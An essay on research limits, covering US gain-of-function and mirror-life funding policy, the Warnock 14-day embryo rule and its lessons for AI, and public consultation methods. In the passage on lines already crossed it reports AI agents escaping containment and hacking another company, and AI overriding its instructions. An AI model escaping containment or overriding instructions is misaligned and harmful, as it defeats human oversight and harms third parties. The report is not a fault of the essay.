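| 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease | Required an extra review before funding |
| May 2024 | Similar work from any starting organism, including work that defeats existing immunity, and a wider range of other risky research | Would have required review; never took effect |
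| May 2025 | "Dangerous" work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, judged by seven possible outcomes | Suspended federal funding |
| July 2026 | Work on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or seriously risks one of seven outcomes and could do great harm to society | Bans federal funding |

### From named viruses to predicted harm

The 2014 pause applied to named viruses, so officials could tell which grants to examine, and the NIH identified 21 projects that contained experiments subject to it. But it was still unclear what counted as enhancing a virus. In an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and the result could infect human cells. Some people argued that the pause should have covered this study. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells,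 so the research had not made it more transmissible. The two sides largely agreed about what the researchers had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a gain of function. The NIH reportedly concluded that the study fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 policy.

The 2017 policy replaced the list of viruses with a description of a type of pathogen, which extended it to diseases that nobody had thought to name. However, it excluded natural strains, monitoring viruses in the wild and developing vaccines. It also depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) never defined. One expert told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that some would take this to mean more likely than not and others to mean certain. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that HHS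 could not be sure its reviewers saw every project they should.

HHS reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and September 2022, all on influenza. By July 2025 the NIH had referred four in total for review, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three went ahead after researchers changed or removed parts of them, and the fourth did not get funding. In most of those years the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the agents covered by a separate policy on research open to misuse.

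These figures do not show that officials missed hundreds of dangerous experiments, because a scientist can study a dangerous microbe without enhancing it. Defenders of the policy thought the number was small because little of this research existed. Researchers may also have designed projects to avoid the review, which would count as a success if the redesigned projects were safer. The magazine Reason (2025) reports the critics' view that the rules never restricted the most dangerous experiments. The number of referrals is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the reviewers could examine only what a funding agency sent them. HHS kept the reviewers' names secret, partly because staff had received threats.

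The 2024 policy would have widened the definition to cover pathogens that cause "moderate to severe" disease, where the earlier wording required high virulence, and it would no longer have mattered how harmless the original organism had been. Universities prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff had judged the policy.

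In June 2025 the NIH suspended funding for research that met the order's definition. The replacement policy was due in early September but came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. Until then, scientists faced a prohibition without the detailed rules meant to explain it.

### The 2026 policy

The United States Government's new policy (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may receive funding if a new independent body reviews it and finds that it falls outside the prohibition.

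The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the HHS agency responsible for health emergencies, calls this "a single, clear standard". It is a single standard but not a very clear one, because a scientist must decide whether a risk is "substantial", which means a ban, or merely potential, which means a review. The policy explains that a potential outcome is one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which partly fills the gap that the GAO found in the 2017 rules, but it gives no similar explanation of "substantial".

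The government also presents the policy as a red line for research that should not happen "in any circumstance". But according to a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the possible medical benefits against the possible harm. This makes the limit closer to a standard than to a red line.

Enforcement is stricter than before, although the lead researcher makes the first judgement on whether a proposal falls within the definition. Researchers must declare that judgement in writing, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Anyone who discovers during a project that it may fall within the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government will publish the reviewers' names.

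The policy's main gap is private research. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens is done in the private sector, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Institutions that take federal money must report relevant work that others pay for, but the government only encourages wholly private laboratories to follow equivalent procedures. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law. The ban also excludes purely computational work, such as designing an organism with software, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

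*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects already suspended will stay suspended until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system is working. The policy set a mid-November deadline for guidance to research institutions and gave those institutions until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

Scientists disagree about whether the change is an improvement. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomes it because no list can include everything that biologists might invent. Other specialists warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Infection Control Today, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).

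The evidence does not settle the argument over gain-of-function research. Seven of the eight experts the GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said the research had advanced knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications the GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, although some raised the possibility that COVID-19 had, and one expert was convinced that it had. Better wording alone will probably not reconcile people who disagree this much about both the benefits and the harm.

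### Mirror life: a limit before the capability

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, allowing it to infect people, animals and plants. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop, summarises the warning. The scientists asked for a moratorium and a public discussion.

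Mirror life may be more than ten years away and would need a large investment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some of the scientists who gave the warning had worked towards creating mirror life before changing their minds. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The moratorium therefore disrupts researchers' work even less than the 14-day limit did in 1984.

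Public bodies responded quickly to mirror life, although the technology doesn't exist. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two private funders promised not to fund such work, according to ECOticias, an environmental news site. The World Health Organization published questions and answers on the danger in February 2026, the same site reported in *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Scientists and officials also met in Paris, Manchester and the United States during 2025. The Carnegie Endowment suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government regulation.

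The American policy of July 2026 went further, adding the "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote to the research that federal agencies may not fund. The rule covers only federally funded research, but restraint in that research no longer depends on scientists' promises.

The end point of mirror-life research is unusually easy to state, because a self-replicating mirror organism either exists or does not. Schelling thought people could agree on conspicuous breaks of this kind. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by United Nations University, distinguishes such organisms from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and carry little risk. Few people want to ban mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

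The disagreement is about the work leading up to a mirror organism. A limit that applied only to the finished organism would leave no margin for error, because the first violation could be disastrous. An earlier limit would restrict research that has other uses. According to *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post, *Nature* published both a commentary on whether research in mirror-image molecular biology should stop and a report on the growing debate over restrictions in September 2025. The American footnote does not resolve the disagreement, because the policy never defines a mirror organism or specifies the stage at which work towards one must stop.

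Early limits are attractive because nobody has yet built a career or a company on the forbidden work. But they rest on forecasts, and if scientists have overestimated the danger of mirror life, nobody may ever do the research that would reveal the error. If the scientists are right, the limit will first be seriously tested when mirror life becomes possible and somebody has a reason to want it.

### Comparing the three

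| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A technique, with safeguards graded by risk | An outcome that someone must predict | A finished organism, with earlier steps in dispute |
| Enforcement | Conditions on NIH funding; local law in Cambridge | Loss of federal funding | A US funding ban; elsewhere mostly recommendations and promises |
| Route for revision | The NIH changes the rules after public comment | The White House can replace the policy and must review it at least every four years | In the US, the same review; no agreed procedure elsewhere |

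The boundary for recombinant DNA was the easiest to apply, because researchers know when they are using a technique, but it was also the least accurate measure of danger. Each revision of the gain-of-function policies came closer to covering what people feared but was harder to apply, as one would expect when a rule is based on the harm itself instead of a proxy for it.

Both older limits were also easy to change, with very different results. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps as evidence accumulated, and the basic system survived. Gain-of-function policy changed with the politics of the White House, and the 2024 version was dropped the day before it would have taken effect. Making a limit easy to revise seems to help only if people broadly agree on what should justify a change.

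Three famous cases cannot prove much, however, because of how they became famous. ORF Middle East, a think tank, is one of many to compare the mirror-life debate with Asilomar. Asilomar is an attractive model partly because biotechnology flourished afterwards without a disaster. If the early experiments had caused an epidemic, people might now cite the same meeting as a warning against letting scientists regulate themselves. Gain-of-function policy, by contrast, is famous in large part because people suspect it failed to prevent a pandemic.

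Studying only famous successes can't show whether clear boundaries make limits last. If eight out of ten well-known limits that lasted had clear boundaries, but so did eight out of ten forgotten limits that collapsed, then clarity made no difference. The cases most likely to be missing are moratoriums that nobody observed, rules that worked so quietly that no one wrote about them, and restrictions that stopped valuable research before anyone knew its value.

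These cases are also not independent. The NIH administered the limit on recombinant DNA and much of the one on gain-of-function research, and the American ban on funding mirror life is a footnote to the gain-of-function policy. A fairer test would take every moratorium that scientists or governments proposed in several fields over a fixed period, including those that came to nothing, and compare those that held with those that did not.

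## Comparison: how far the embryo precedent applies to AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has done the most to present the Warnock committee as a model for AI. Her book *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024) draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. In her account of IVF, a philosopher led a mixed group to limits that most people could accept, scientists were largely free within those limits, and clear law encouraged investment. Harding rejects the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In a summary of the book, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she says she cares more about the political details of her cases than the technical ones.

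Members of the House of Lords have since called for an inquiry into AI like Warnock's. A different Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, asked ministers to consider one in January 2026. Baroness Harding (2026) argued in *AI Systems* that Britain's AI Security Institute studies what models do, but that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do. When she repeated the request later that month, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, responded by praising the institute's scientific work (Lloyd and Harding, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). Clement-Jones (2026) recalled in *Superintelligent AI* that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that governments had not followed it.

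### Did clear law help British science to grow?

The economic argument matters because it gives AI companies a reason to welcome a limit. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, told the Lords that Warnock's framework became "a national competitive advantage" in embryology and fertility care, though he gave no figures.

Clear limits could plausibly encourage investment, because investors avoid work that a court or minister might suddenly forbid. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics expects legal clarity to strengthen investment in embryo models, whose status is still uncertain. It also warns that a ruling that some models count as embryos could make the resulting medicines harder to patent. But the source it cites is a blog post about patents, and the claim is a forecast about a new field, not a measurement of what happened in Britain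 after 1990.

American experience counts against the claim. *The New Abortion*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, reports that IVF in the United States "goes mostly unregulated" and quotes an estimate that one in fifty American children begins life in a fertility clinic or laboratory dish. Scientists in Wisconsin were the first to obtain human embryonic stem cells, though the United States had no national law like Britain's. Britain's lead in IVF also came before its law, since Louise Brown was born twelve years before the 1990 Act.

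It may be fairer to compare the Warnock settlement with a ban than with an unregulated industry. Enoch Powell's bill of 1985 would have ended most embryo research, and the settlement certainly left British embryologists better off than that. But this comparison gives AI companies less reason to accept regulation. Embryologists accepted licences and inspections when they had good reason to fear a ban. AI developers in Britain already have most of the freedom they want, and in February 2026 the government promised to legislate only "where necessary", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026).

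The history does support the more modest claim that a strict limit and an inspectorate did not stop the field from growing. How much that should reassure AI companies depends on how similar the two technologies are.

### Feature by feature

| | Embryo research in 1984 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | Clinics and laboratories with access to donated eggs and embryos | A few companies with very large data centres |
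| Physical trace | An embryo in a dish, with dated records | Chips, buildings and electricity use, but little trace of a new algorithm or a copied model |
| Natural marker | The primitive streak, at about 15 days | None that experts agree on |
| Distance from the proposed line | Five or six days reached, against a limit of 14 | Superintelligence not reached; AI already leads some AI research |
| Money that depends on crossing it | Very little | Possibly much of the return that investors expect |
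| Subject of the dispute | What people owe to an embryo | Mostly how likely and how serious the harm is |
| Reach of one country's limit | Every embryo in that country's laboratories | Only systems built in that country |

Limits are easier to apply to frontier AI than to embryo research in one respect, because AI has few frontier developers and they need large, visible facilities, while an embryologist can work in one room. American private investors put about $286 billion into AI in 2025, and China's government has pledged $295 billion over five years, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*. One sceptical peer told the Lords that superintelligent AI would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and would be easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while Britain held back. That doesn't fit the industry today, but the argument will become stronger if better algorithms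 reduce the computing power required. Theft is already a problem, because a thief can copy a trained model like any other file.

Embryo research had a much better unit of measurement than AI research has. Warnock defended the number 14 by saying that "everyone can count up to 14" and can keep records, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). A day is also the same length in every laboratory and every year, whereas the capability gained from a unit of training compute varies.

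A legal limit could instead be based on a scale of ability, but regulators would need an agreed way to place a model on it. Lord Tarassenko, another speaker in the Lords debate, described a five-level scale from Google DeepMind that runs from the level of an unskilled person to a system that outperforms everyone. In January 2026 he placed general-purpose AI on the lowest level. By the end of the year Anthropic was reporting that Claude led a quarter of its AI research, work that most people would not expect an unskilled person to do.

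### Lines that nobody has reached

The Warnock committee forbade something that nobody could yet do. Baroness Harding's figure of "a couple of days" understated how close scientists were, but she was right that they had not got there. A ban on superintelligence in December 2026 would have the same advantage of coming before anyone could do what it forbids. Hunt relies on this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* when he praises Britain for regulating powerful technologies before they had fully materialised.

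AI developers have already crossed some other proposed lines. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited an OpenAI security incident in July 2026 as evidence that AI can override its instructions. Companies also use AI every day to automate their own research. A limit on that would mean giving up work in progress. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA asked the same of biologists, but that pause lasted only months.

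A larger difference is commercial. IVF grew into what Franklin calls a "multi-billion-dollar biomedical sector", but clinics normally transfer or freeze embryos within a week of fertilisation, so their income never depended on keeping embryos past day 14. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have made superintelligence an explicit goal, as Clement-Jones told the Lords. Hunt and Miotti both reply that a ban would not affect beneficial AI. That is probably true of most products now on sale, but it is less clear for the models investors are funding, because nobody knows how much of their commercial value would come from abilities close to the banned ones.

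### Moral status and risk

The bioethicist Sarah Chan describes the 14-day rule as a compromise between different views of the embryo's moral status, according to BioEdge (2026). Such a compromise can succeed just by winning acceptance, because even if someone thinks 14 days is the wrong limit, the rule does not cause accidents for the people who live under it.

The most serious objection to copying Warnock is that a compromise about a hazard can win everyone's acceptance and still fail. Suppose one group wants AI development to stop at level 5 on some scale of capability, another wants it to stop at level 15, and they settle on 10. If control breaks down at level 8, the agreed limit is too high to protect anyone, however fair the compromise was.

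Evidence can change disputes about risk, which is one advantage they have over moral disputes. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after studying the hazards, but no experiment could have proved the Warnock committee's dissenters wrong about the embryo's moral status.

The dispute about AI is also partly moral. One peer cited reviews that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at between 5% and 20%, and added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. Testing may eventually narrow those estimates, but it cannot settle how much danger a company should be allowed to impose on other people in exchange for better medicines or higher growth. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and a body like Warnock's would be well suited to it. Tarassenko supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, though he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

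In *Beyond Huxley's World*, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggests that even the neighbouring field of gene editing may be easier to govern than AI. Society could treat gene editing as a public-health measure and make it available to everyone, but AI has no single purpose around which to design an institution.

### One country and two years

No international code governs embryo research. Each country makes its own rules, though many in Europe and North America copied or adapted the 14-day limit, as Matthews and Gallego Marquez (2022) explain in *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. This arrangement works tolerably well for embryos, because British law protects an embryo in Cambridge whatever scientists do in New York. Miotti argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so a national ban has to lead to an international one. A British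 limit would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London but would not cover most of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Book Review*, Canon Mike Williams agrees with Verity Harding's book that people and governments should decide the principles, but he doubts that one nation's example is much use for a global industry in which companies, not states, set the pace. Hunt answers that Britain can lead others by example, and the spread of the 14-day limit gives him some support. However, the limit spread mostly while nobody could grow an embryo to day 14, so other countries gave up nothing by copying it, whereas they might give up a great deal by copying a British limit on frontier AI.

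Williams also worries about speed. The Warnock committee took two years to report, and Parliament took another six to act. People had already been discussing many of the issues for at least a decade before the committee met, according to *Infertility*, a book chapter about its work. An AI committee appointed now might spend its first year studying systems that companies would replace by the second year.

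But delay is partly a choice. If ministers had set up a committee when the Lords first suggested it in 2018, and it had kept to Warnock's timetable, it would have reported before ChatGPT existed. It might have struggled to say anything precise about systems nobody had yet seen, whereas Warnock's members could visit an IVF clinic. The embryologists' own stopgap, the Voluntary Licensing Authority, is easier to copy.

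### Bombs, aircraft and medicines

People on both sides use the nuclear comparison. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, uses it to support a ban on superintelligence, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Hunt points to the arms treaties of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The sceptical peer drew the opposite lesson, arguing that nuclear bombs spread even though they need uranium and huge facilities that other countries can watch.

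The comparison with nuclear weapons fits AI better than embryo research does in two respects, since the danger crosses borders and rivals fear falling behind. It fits badly in others, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and no private market depends on selling warheads. Browne's argument also assumes that governments know when control is about to fail. A government that expects to stop just short of that point may see a strong interest in getting close to it.

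Clement-Jones prefers the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It did not become universal until 2009, although he said every country signed it within two years. It is still useful because its trade restrictions could have a counterpart in AI, where developers depend on imported goods, especially advanced chips.

Aviation and medicines offer a different kind of precedent, since both industries need official approval for their products. Aviation regulators can demand very low failure rates because they have decades of flights and crashes to learn from. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI, and if people lost control of a system, they might not be able to learn from the accident in time. Medicines regulators demand trials before a drug goes on sale. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the Joint Committee on Human Rights' finding that no regulator in Britain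 has the power to test an AI system before release or to block it. A medicines-style licence would fill that gap for products, but a model that a company keeps for its own research might never need one. Some practices from these industries would still carry over to AI. Drawing on other regulated sectors, the Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that voluntary schemes cannot replace regulators with real powers, and that the companies being tested should not design the tests.

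### Which lessons carry over

Verity Harding's subject is how a divided society reached a decision, and she could fairly reply that she never claimed embryos and AI were technically alike. But agreement was much easier in 1984 because the 14-day limit demanded little of scientists, was easy to check and applied in only one country. Even with a good chair, an AI committee would start without most of these advantages.

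Its membership would also be harder to settle. The Morning Star, a socialist newspaper, complained in its review that the "we" in Harding's book is "very much official society", with no role for the labour movement. The same criticism could be made of the Warnock committee, most of whose sixteen members came from the professions. That mattered less for embryo research than it would for a technology that could change most people's jobs. According to TIME, Harding wants to avoid purely top-down regulation. The lay review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is probably a better guide for that than the Warnock committee.

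Warnock's reasons for insisting on a licensing body are not specific to embryos, and Britain has no equivalent body for AI. Setting limits early, as she did, is also worth copying where it is still possible. This favours limits on superintelligence or on research without human supervision over limits that companies have already passed.

The whole method fits best where a national law can protect people by itself. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and the improper use of biometric data, after a public consultation on the details. Disputes over these uses are largely about what people owe one another, and a British ban would protect people in Britain even if no other country followed. For frontier research, a committee like Warnock's could give the government a clear position and a regulator to apply it at home, but the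 protection would depend on what the United States and China agreed to.

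## Consultations, citizens' panels and surveys

A public body that wants to set a limit can ask people about it in several ways. An open consultation lets anyone reply. It is good for finding objections, practical problems and organised opposition, but respondents select themselves, so the totals do not measure public opinion. Experts can establish what is technically possible and how a rule would affect the work, though they often have a stake in the answer. A sample survey puts the same questions to a group that resembles the population. It can estimate how many people hold a view, but many respondents may be thinking about the subject for the first time.

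A deliberative panel is a small group, meant to resemble the public, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views. It can show what people think once they understand a question, and why, but it is usually too small to produce reliable percentages. The Warnock committee relied on open submissions and expert evidence, while the Cambridge review board worked much like a deliberative panel.

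### Three answers about the 14-day limit

The choice of method can change the result. In 2023 the HFEA held an open consultation on fertility law. Hopkins Van Mil's *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023) reports on a deliberative panel. Ipsos' *Fertility* (2026) tabulates the British results of a sample survey.

| | HFEA consultation | Hopkins Van Mil dialogue | Ipsos survey |
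|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6,803 responses from anyone who wished to reply | 70 people chosen to reflect the population | 2,217 adults, matched to the population by quotas and weighting |
| Format | Questionnaire, open for about six weeks | More than 15 hours of activities | Online questionnaire |
| Question | Should the law allow future changes through regulations? | Open discussion with no fixed options | Is the 14-day limit too long, too short or about right? |
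| Result | 97% of the members of the public who answered said no | "Many" supported an extension or another change | 56% of those asked said "about right" |

### Checking the 97%

The 97% figure comes from *Plans to remove 14-day limit for experimenting on embryos rejected by 97%*, by Right To Life UK, which campaigns against abortion and embryo research. The arithmetic is correct, since 4,429 of the 4,563 members of the public who answered the question disagreed with the proposal. The HFEA (2023) gives 80% in its overview of the consultation because it divides by all 5,522 members of the public who took part, including those who skipped this question.

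The headline is less accurate about what people rejected. The HFEA asked whether Parliament should change the Act so that ministers could make "future amendments and extensions" through regulations, not whether to remove the 14-day limit. Right To Life UK can fairly reply that the HFEA introduced the question by discussing the benefits of a 28-day limit, and that regulations would make such a change easier. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre went further in *A briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) consultation*, telling readers that the proposal would permit experiments "without time limit".

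Many respondents therefore probably had the limit in mind. But others may have disagreed because they wanted Parliament to debate every important change in full, the reason one research organisation gave. The multiple-choice answers don't show which reason each respondent had.

The public respondents were also unusual. The HFEA found that their replies came largely from an organised response by opponents of all embryo research, and that more than 90% of them left most of the questionnaire blank. Public respondents had a median age of 65, and about 8% lived in Northern Ireland, which has less than 3% of the UK's population. Patients, professionals and organisations answered very differently. Subtraction from Right To Life UK's figures gives 782 answers to the question from these groups, of which only 91 disagreed. The HFEA counted 572 in favour.

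The 97% figure is good evidence that opponents of embryo research can mobilise more than 4,000 people, which matters to any politician considering opening the Act to amendment. But it doesn't measure what most people in Britain think, and the HFEA warned readers against using the results that way.

### Seventy people and fifteen hours

Hopkins Van Mil divided its 70 participants into four groups. Nine people took part in a pilot, and 19 had experience of developmental conditions, fertility treatment or repeated miscarriage. The other 42 were split equally between a group in the north of the country and one in the south. The company looked for a mix of supporters and opponents of embryo research, so that campaigners would not dominate. Each group attended an online seminar and three workshops, where they heard from scientists, regulators, ethicists and philosophers. These sessions lasted more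 than 15 hours in total, according to the Babraham Institute (2023), a biology research centre. The northern and southern groups held their last two workshops in person, in Newcastle and London.

Most participants had never heard of the HFEA or the 14-day limit. By the end, many supported a longer limit or some other change, as long as scientists treated embryos with respect and regulation stayed strict. Some wanted three or four extra days followed by a review, and others preferred 28 days. A few wanted no change, and a few others wanted to abolish the limit or judge each project on its merits.

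The press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023), changed "many" to "most". Readers cannot easily check which word is right, because the organisers offered no options to vote on and their summary of findings gives no count. The phrase "some form of extension" also covers both people who wanted three more days and those who wanted to double the present limit.

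There are other reasons not to treat the dialogue as a vote. More than a quarter of the participants had experience of conditions that the research might help to treat. Some participants favoured 28 days partly because they believed researchers preferred it. The dialogue's funders were Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for public dialogue, and the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, whose scientists study embryos. Participants' reasons are more useful than a count of their preferences. For example, they worried that the research might lead to eugenics or to treatments that only rich people could afford, and these worries have little to do with the number of days.

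### A survey of people who had not studied the subject

In the Ipsos survey, 45% of British adults supported using human embryos to study congenital disease and 21% opposed it. The rest were neutral, did not know or preferred not to answer. Ipsos asked only the supporters and neutral respondents about the 14-day limit, 1,443 people after weighting. Of these, 814 thought the limit was about right, 169 too short and 100 too long. A quarter expressed no view.

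Leaving out the opponents makes the limit look more popular than it is. Of all the adults surveyed, 37% called it about right. Only 8% said that 14 days was too short, so counting everyone also weakens the case for an extension.

A differently worded question produced more support for change. The survey also covered the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, and Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports the averages for the four countries. Among supporters and neutrals, 51% said "about right" and 27% "don't know", so at most 22% called the limit too short. Yet 43% agreed that finding new treatments for congenital diseases would justify an extension to 28 days. People seem to be more willing to move the limit when the question mentions a benefit. The trust commissioned the survey and wants a longer limit, so it deserves some credit for publishing the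 "about right" result, which gives its campaign little support.

The three results are compatible. A determined minority opposes the research altogether, most people who have a view and do not oppose the research would keep the current limit, and many people who spend hours learning about the science would accept a longer limit with conditions. A public body that used only one method would have missed at least one of these facts.

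### The Citizens' Summit

The organisers of the 2023 dialogue recommended repeating the exercise with more people. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced a panel of more than 100 people, chosen from a standing Ipsos panel to reflect the UK population. Members were to spend 25 hours over two months, in four online sessions and two in person, learning about embryo research first, then deliberating and reaching conclusions.

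The council had already begun a separate series of 41 discussions with 135 people, described in Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Community conversations exploring people’s views on the 14-day rule* (2025). These participants came from groups that medical research often overlooks, or had relevant personal experience. They can raise concerns that a general panel might miss, but counting them with the panel would make the combined group less representative of the population.

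The council planned to publish a final report on both exercises in autumn 2026. According to the minutes of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), Ipsos found that the two groups shared many values and principles. The outside advisers at the meeting asked whether anyone had recorded how participants' views changed. They also wanted the report to include people who favoured a lower limit or no limit. Both additions would make the Summit more informative than the 2023 dialogue.

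### Mitochondrial donation

In 2012 ministers asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg. About 30 people took part in deliberative workshops, interviewers surveyed nearly 1,000 adults, and the HFEA held two public meetings and a discussion with patients. It also published an open questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 replies.

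The methods produced different results here too. Most replies to the open questionnaire opposed the treatment, while workshop and survey participants were broadly favourable. In March 2013 the HFEA advised ministers that there was general support, provided the treatment was safe enough and well regulated. Critics objected that the HFEA had discounted the questionnaire, the only large exercise open to anyone. A public body can answer this criticism better if it announces in advance how it will use each method, such as the survey to estimate support and the questionnaire to collect objections.

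MPs approved the treatment in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Ten years after the consultation, the Association of Medical Research Charities told the HFEA that early engagement with patients, scientists and the public had allowed the law to change without a loss of public confidence. The association supports medical research, so it is not neutral. Patients had also campaigned for the treatment, and scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its safety, so it is hard to isolate the consultation's effect on the vote.

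### Asking the public about AI

Open consultations on AI can attract very different respondents. In late 2024 the European Commission asked for views on how to interpret the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The think tank CEPS analysed the nearly 400 replies for the Commission and found that about 47% came from industry and less than 6% from individual citizens, whereas members of the public had sent 81% of the responses to the HFEA. The difference probably reflects organisation more than how much people care. Campaigners had alerted their supporters to the HFEA's questionnaire, while technology companies employ people to read and answer documents like the Commission's. The EU had also already adopted the prohibitions, so respondents could influence only how officials explained them.

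Citizens' panels on AI have mostly discussed its uses. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and its partners held two five-day juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in all. The jurors considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They put accuracy first for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. A survey with only a general question about whether AI should explain its decisions would have hidden this distinction. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. These panels are good evidence that people without technical training can reason about AI, but none of them had to decide which frontier research to forbid.

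In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. The survey found that 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

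Both sponsors want restrictions, but question wording alone is unlikely to explain support on this scale. It is less clear what people were supporting, because the American figure combines those who would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety with those who would never allow it. A licensing system might satisfy the first group but not the second, which would accept only a permanent ban. "Smarter than human" is also vague. A respondent might picture a chatbot that already writes better code than most people or a machine that could overthrow a government.

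The embryo survey suggests how to improve such polls. Pollsters should report how many people answered "don't know", since about a quarter of those asked about the 14-day limit had no view. They should also ask about both the dangers of superintelligence and the drawbacks of a ban. From a single question about a ban, legislators cannot tell whether someone who supports it in general would hesitate if it delayed a cancer treatment.

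### What AI researchers think of red lines

Experts disagree about limits too. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed about automated AI research, and 25 agreed. They spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading AI companies, four had previously worked for one, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses or nonprofits. Ten joined through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

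Twenty of the interviewees described automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because about six in seven of the people invited did not take part, and those who worry about the subject were probably keener to discuss it. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published its 2026 figures on how much research Claude leads, and those figures may have changed some minds. The interviews are more useful as a collection of arguments.

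The interviewees disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties. One objection is that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger. Suppose a law banned any model that scored above 90% on a certain programming test. An outsider could check the score, but a model might pass the test and still be useless at research, or fail it and be very good at designing other models. A law against "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to what people fear, but it might also ban ordinary software that makes other software run faster.

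This is a strong objection to relying on one measurement forever, but not to concrete limits in general. The Warnock committee accepted a similar mismatch in return for a number that anyone could count. One former employee of a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude limit can work if its relation to the danger stays fairly steady and it leaves a margin for error. The first condition is much harder to meet in AI, where a new training method can within months change what a given test score means.

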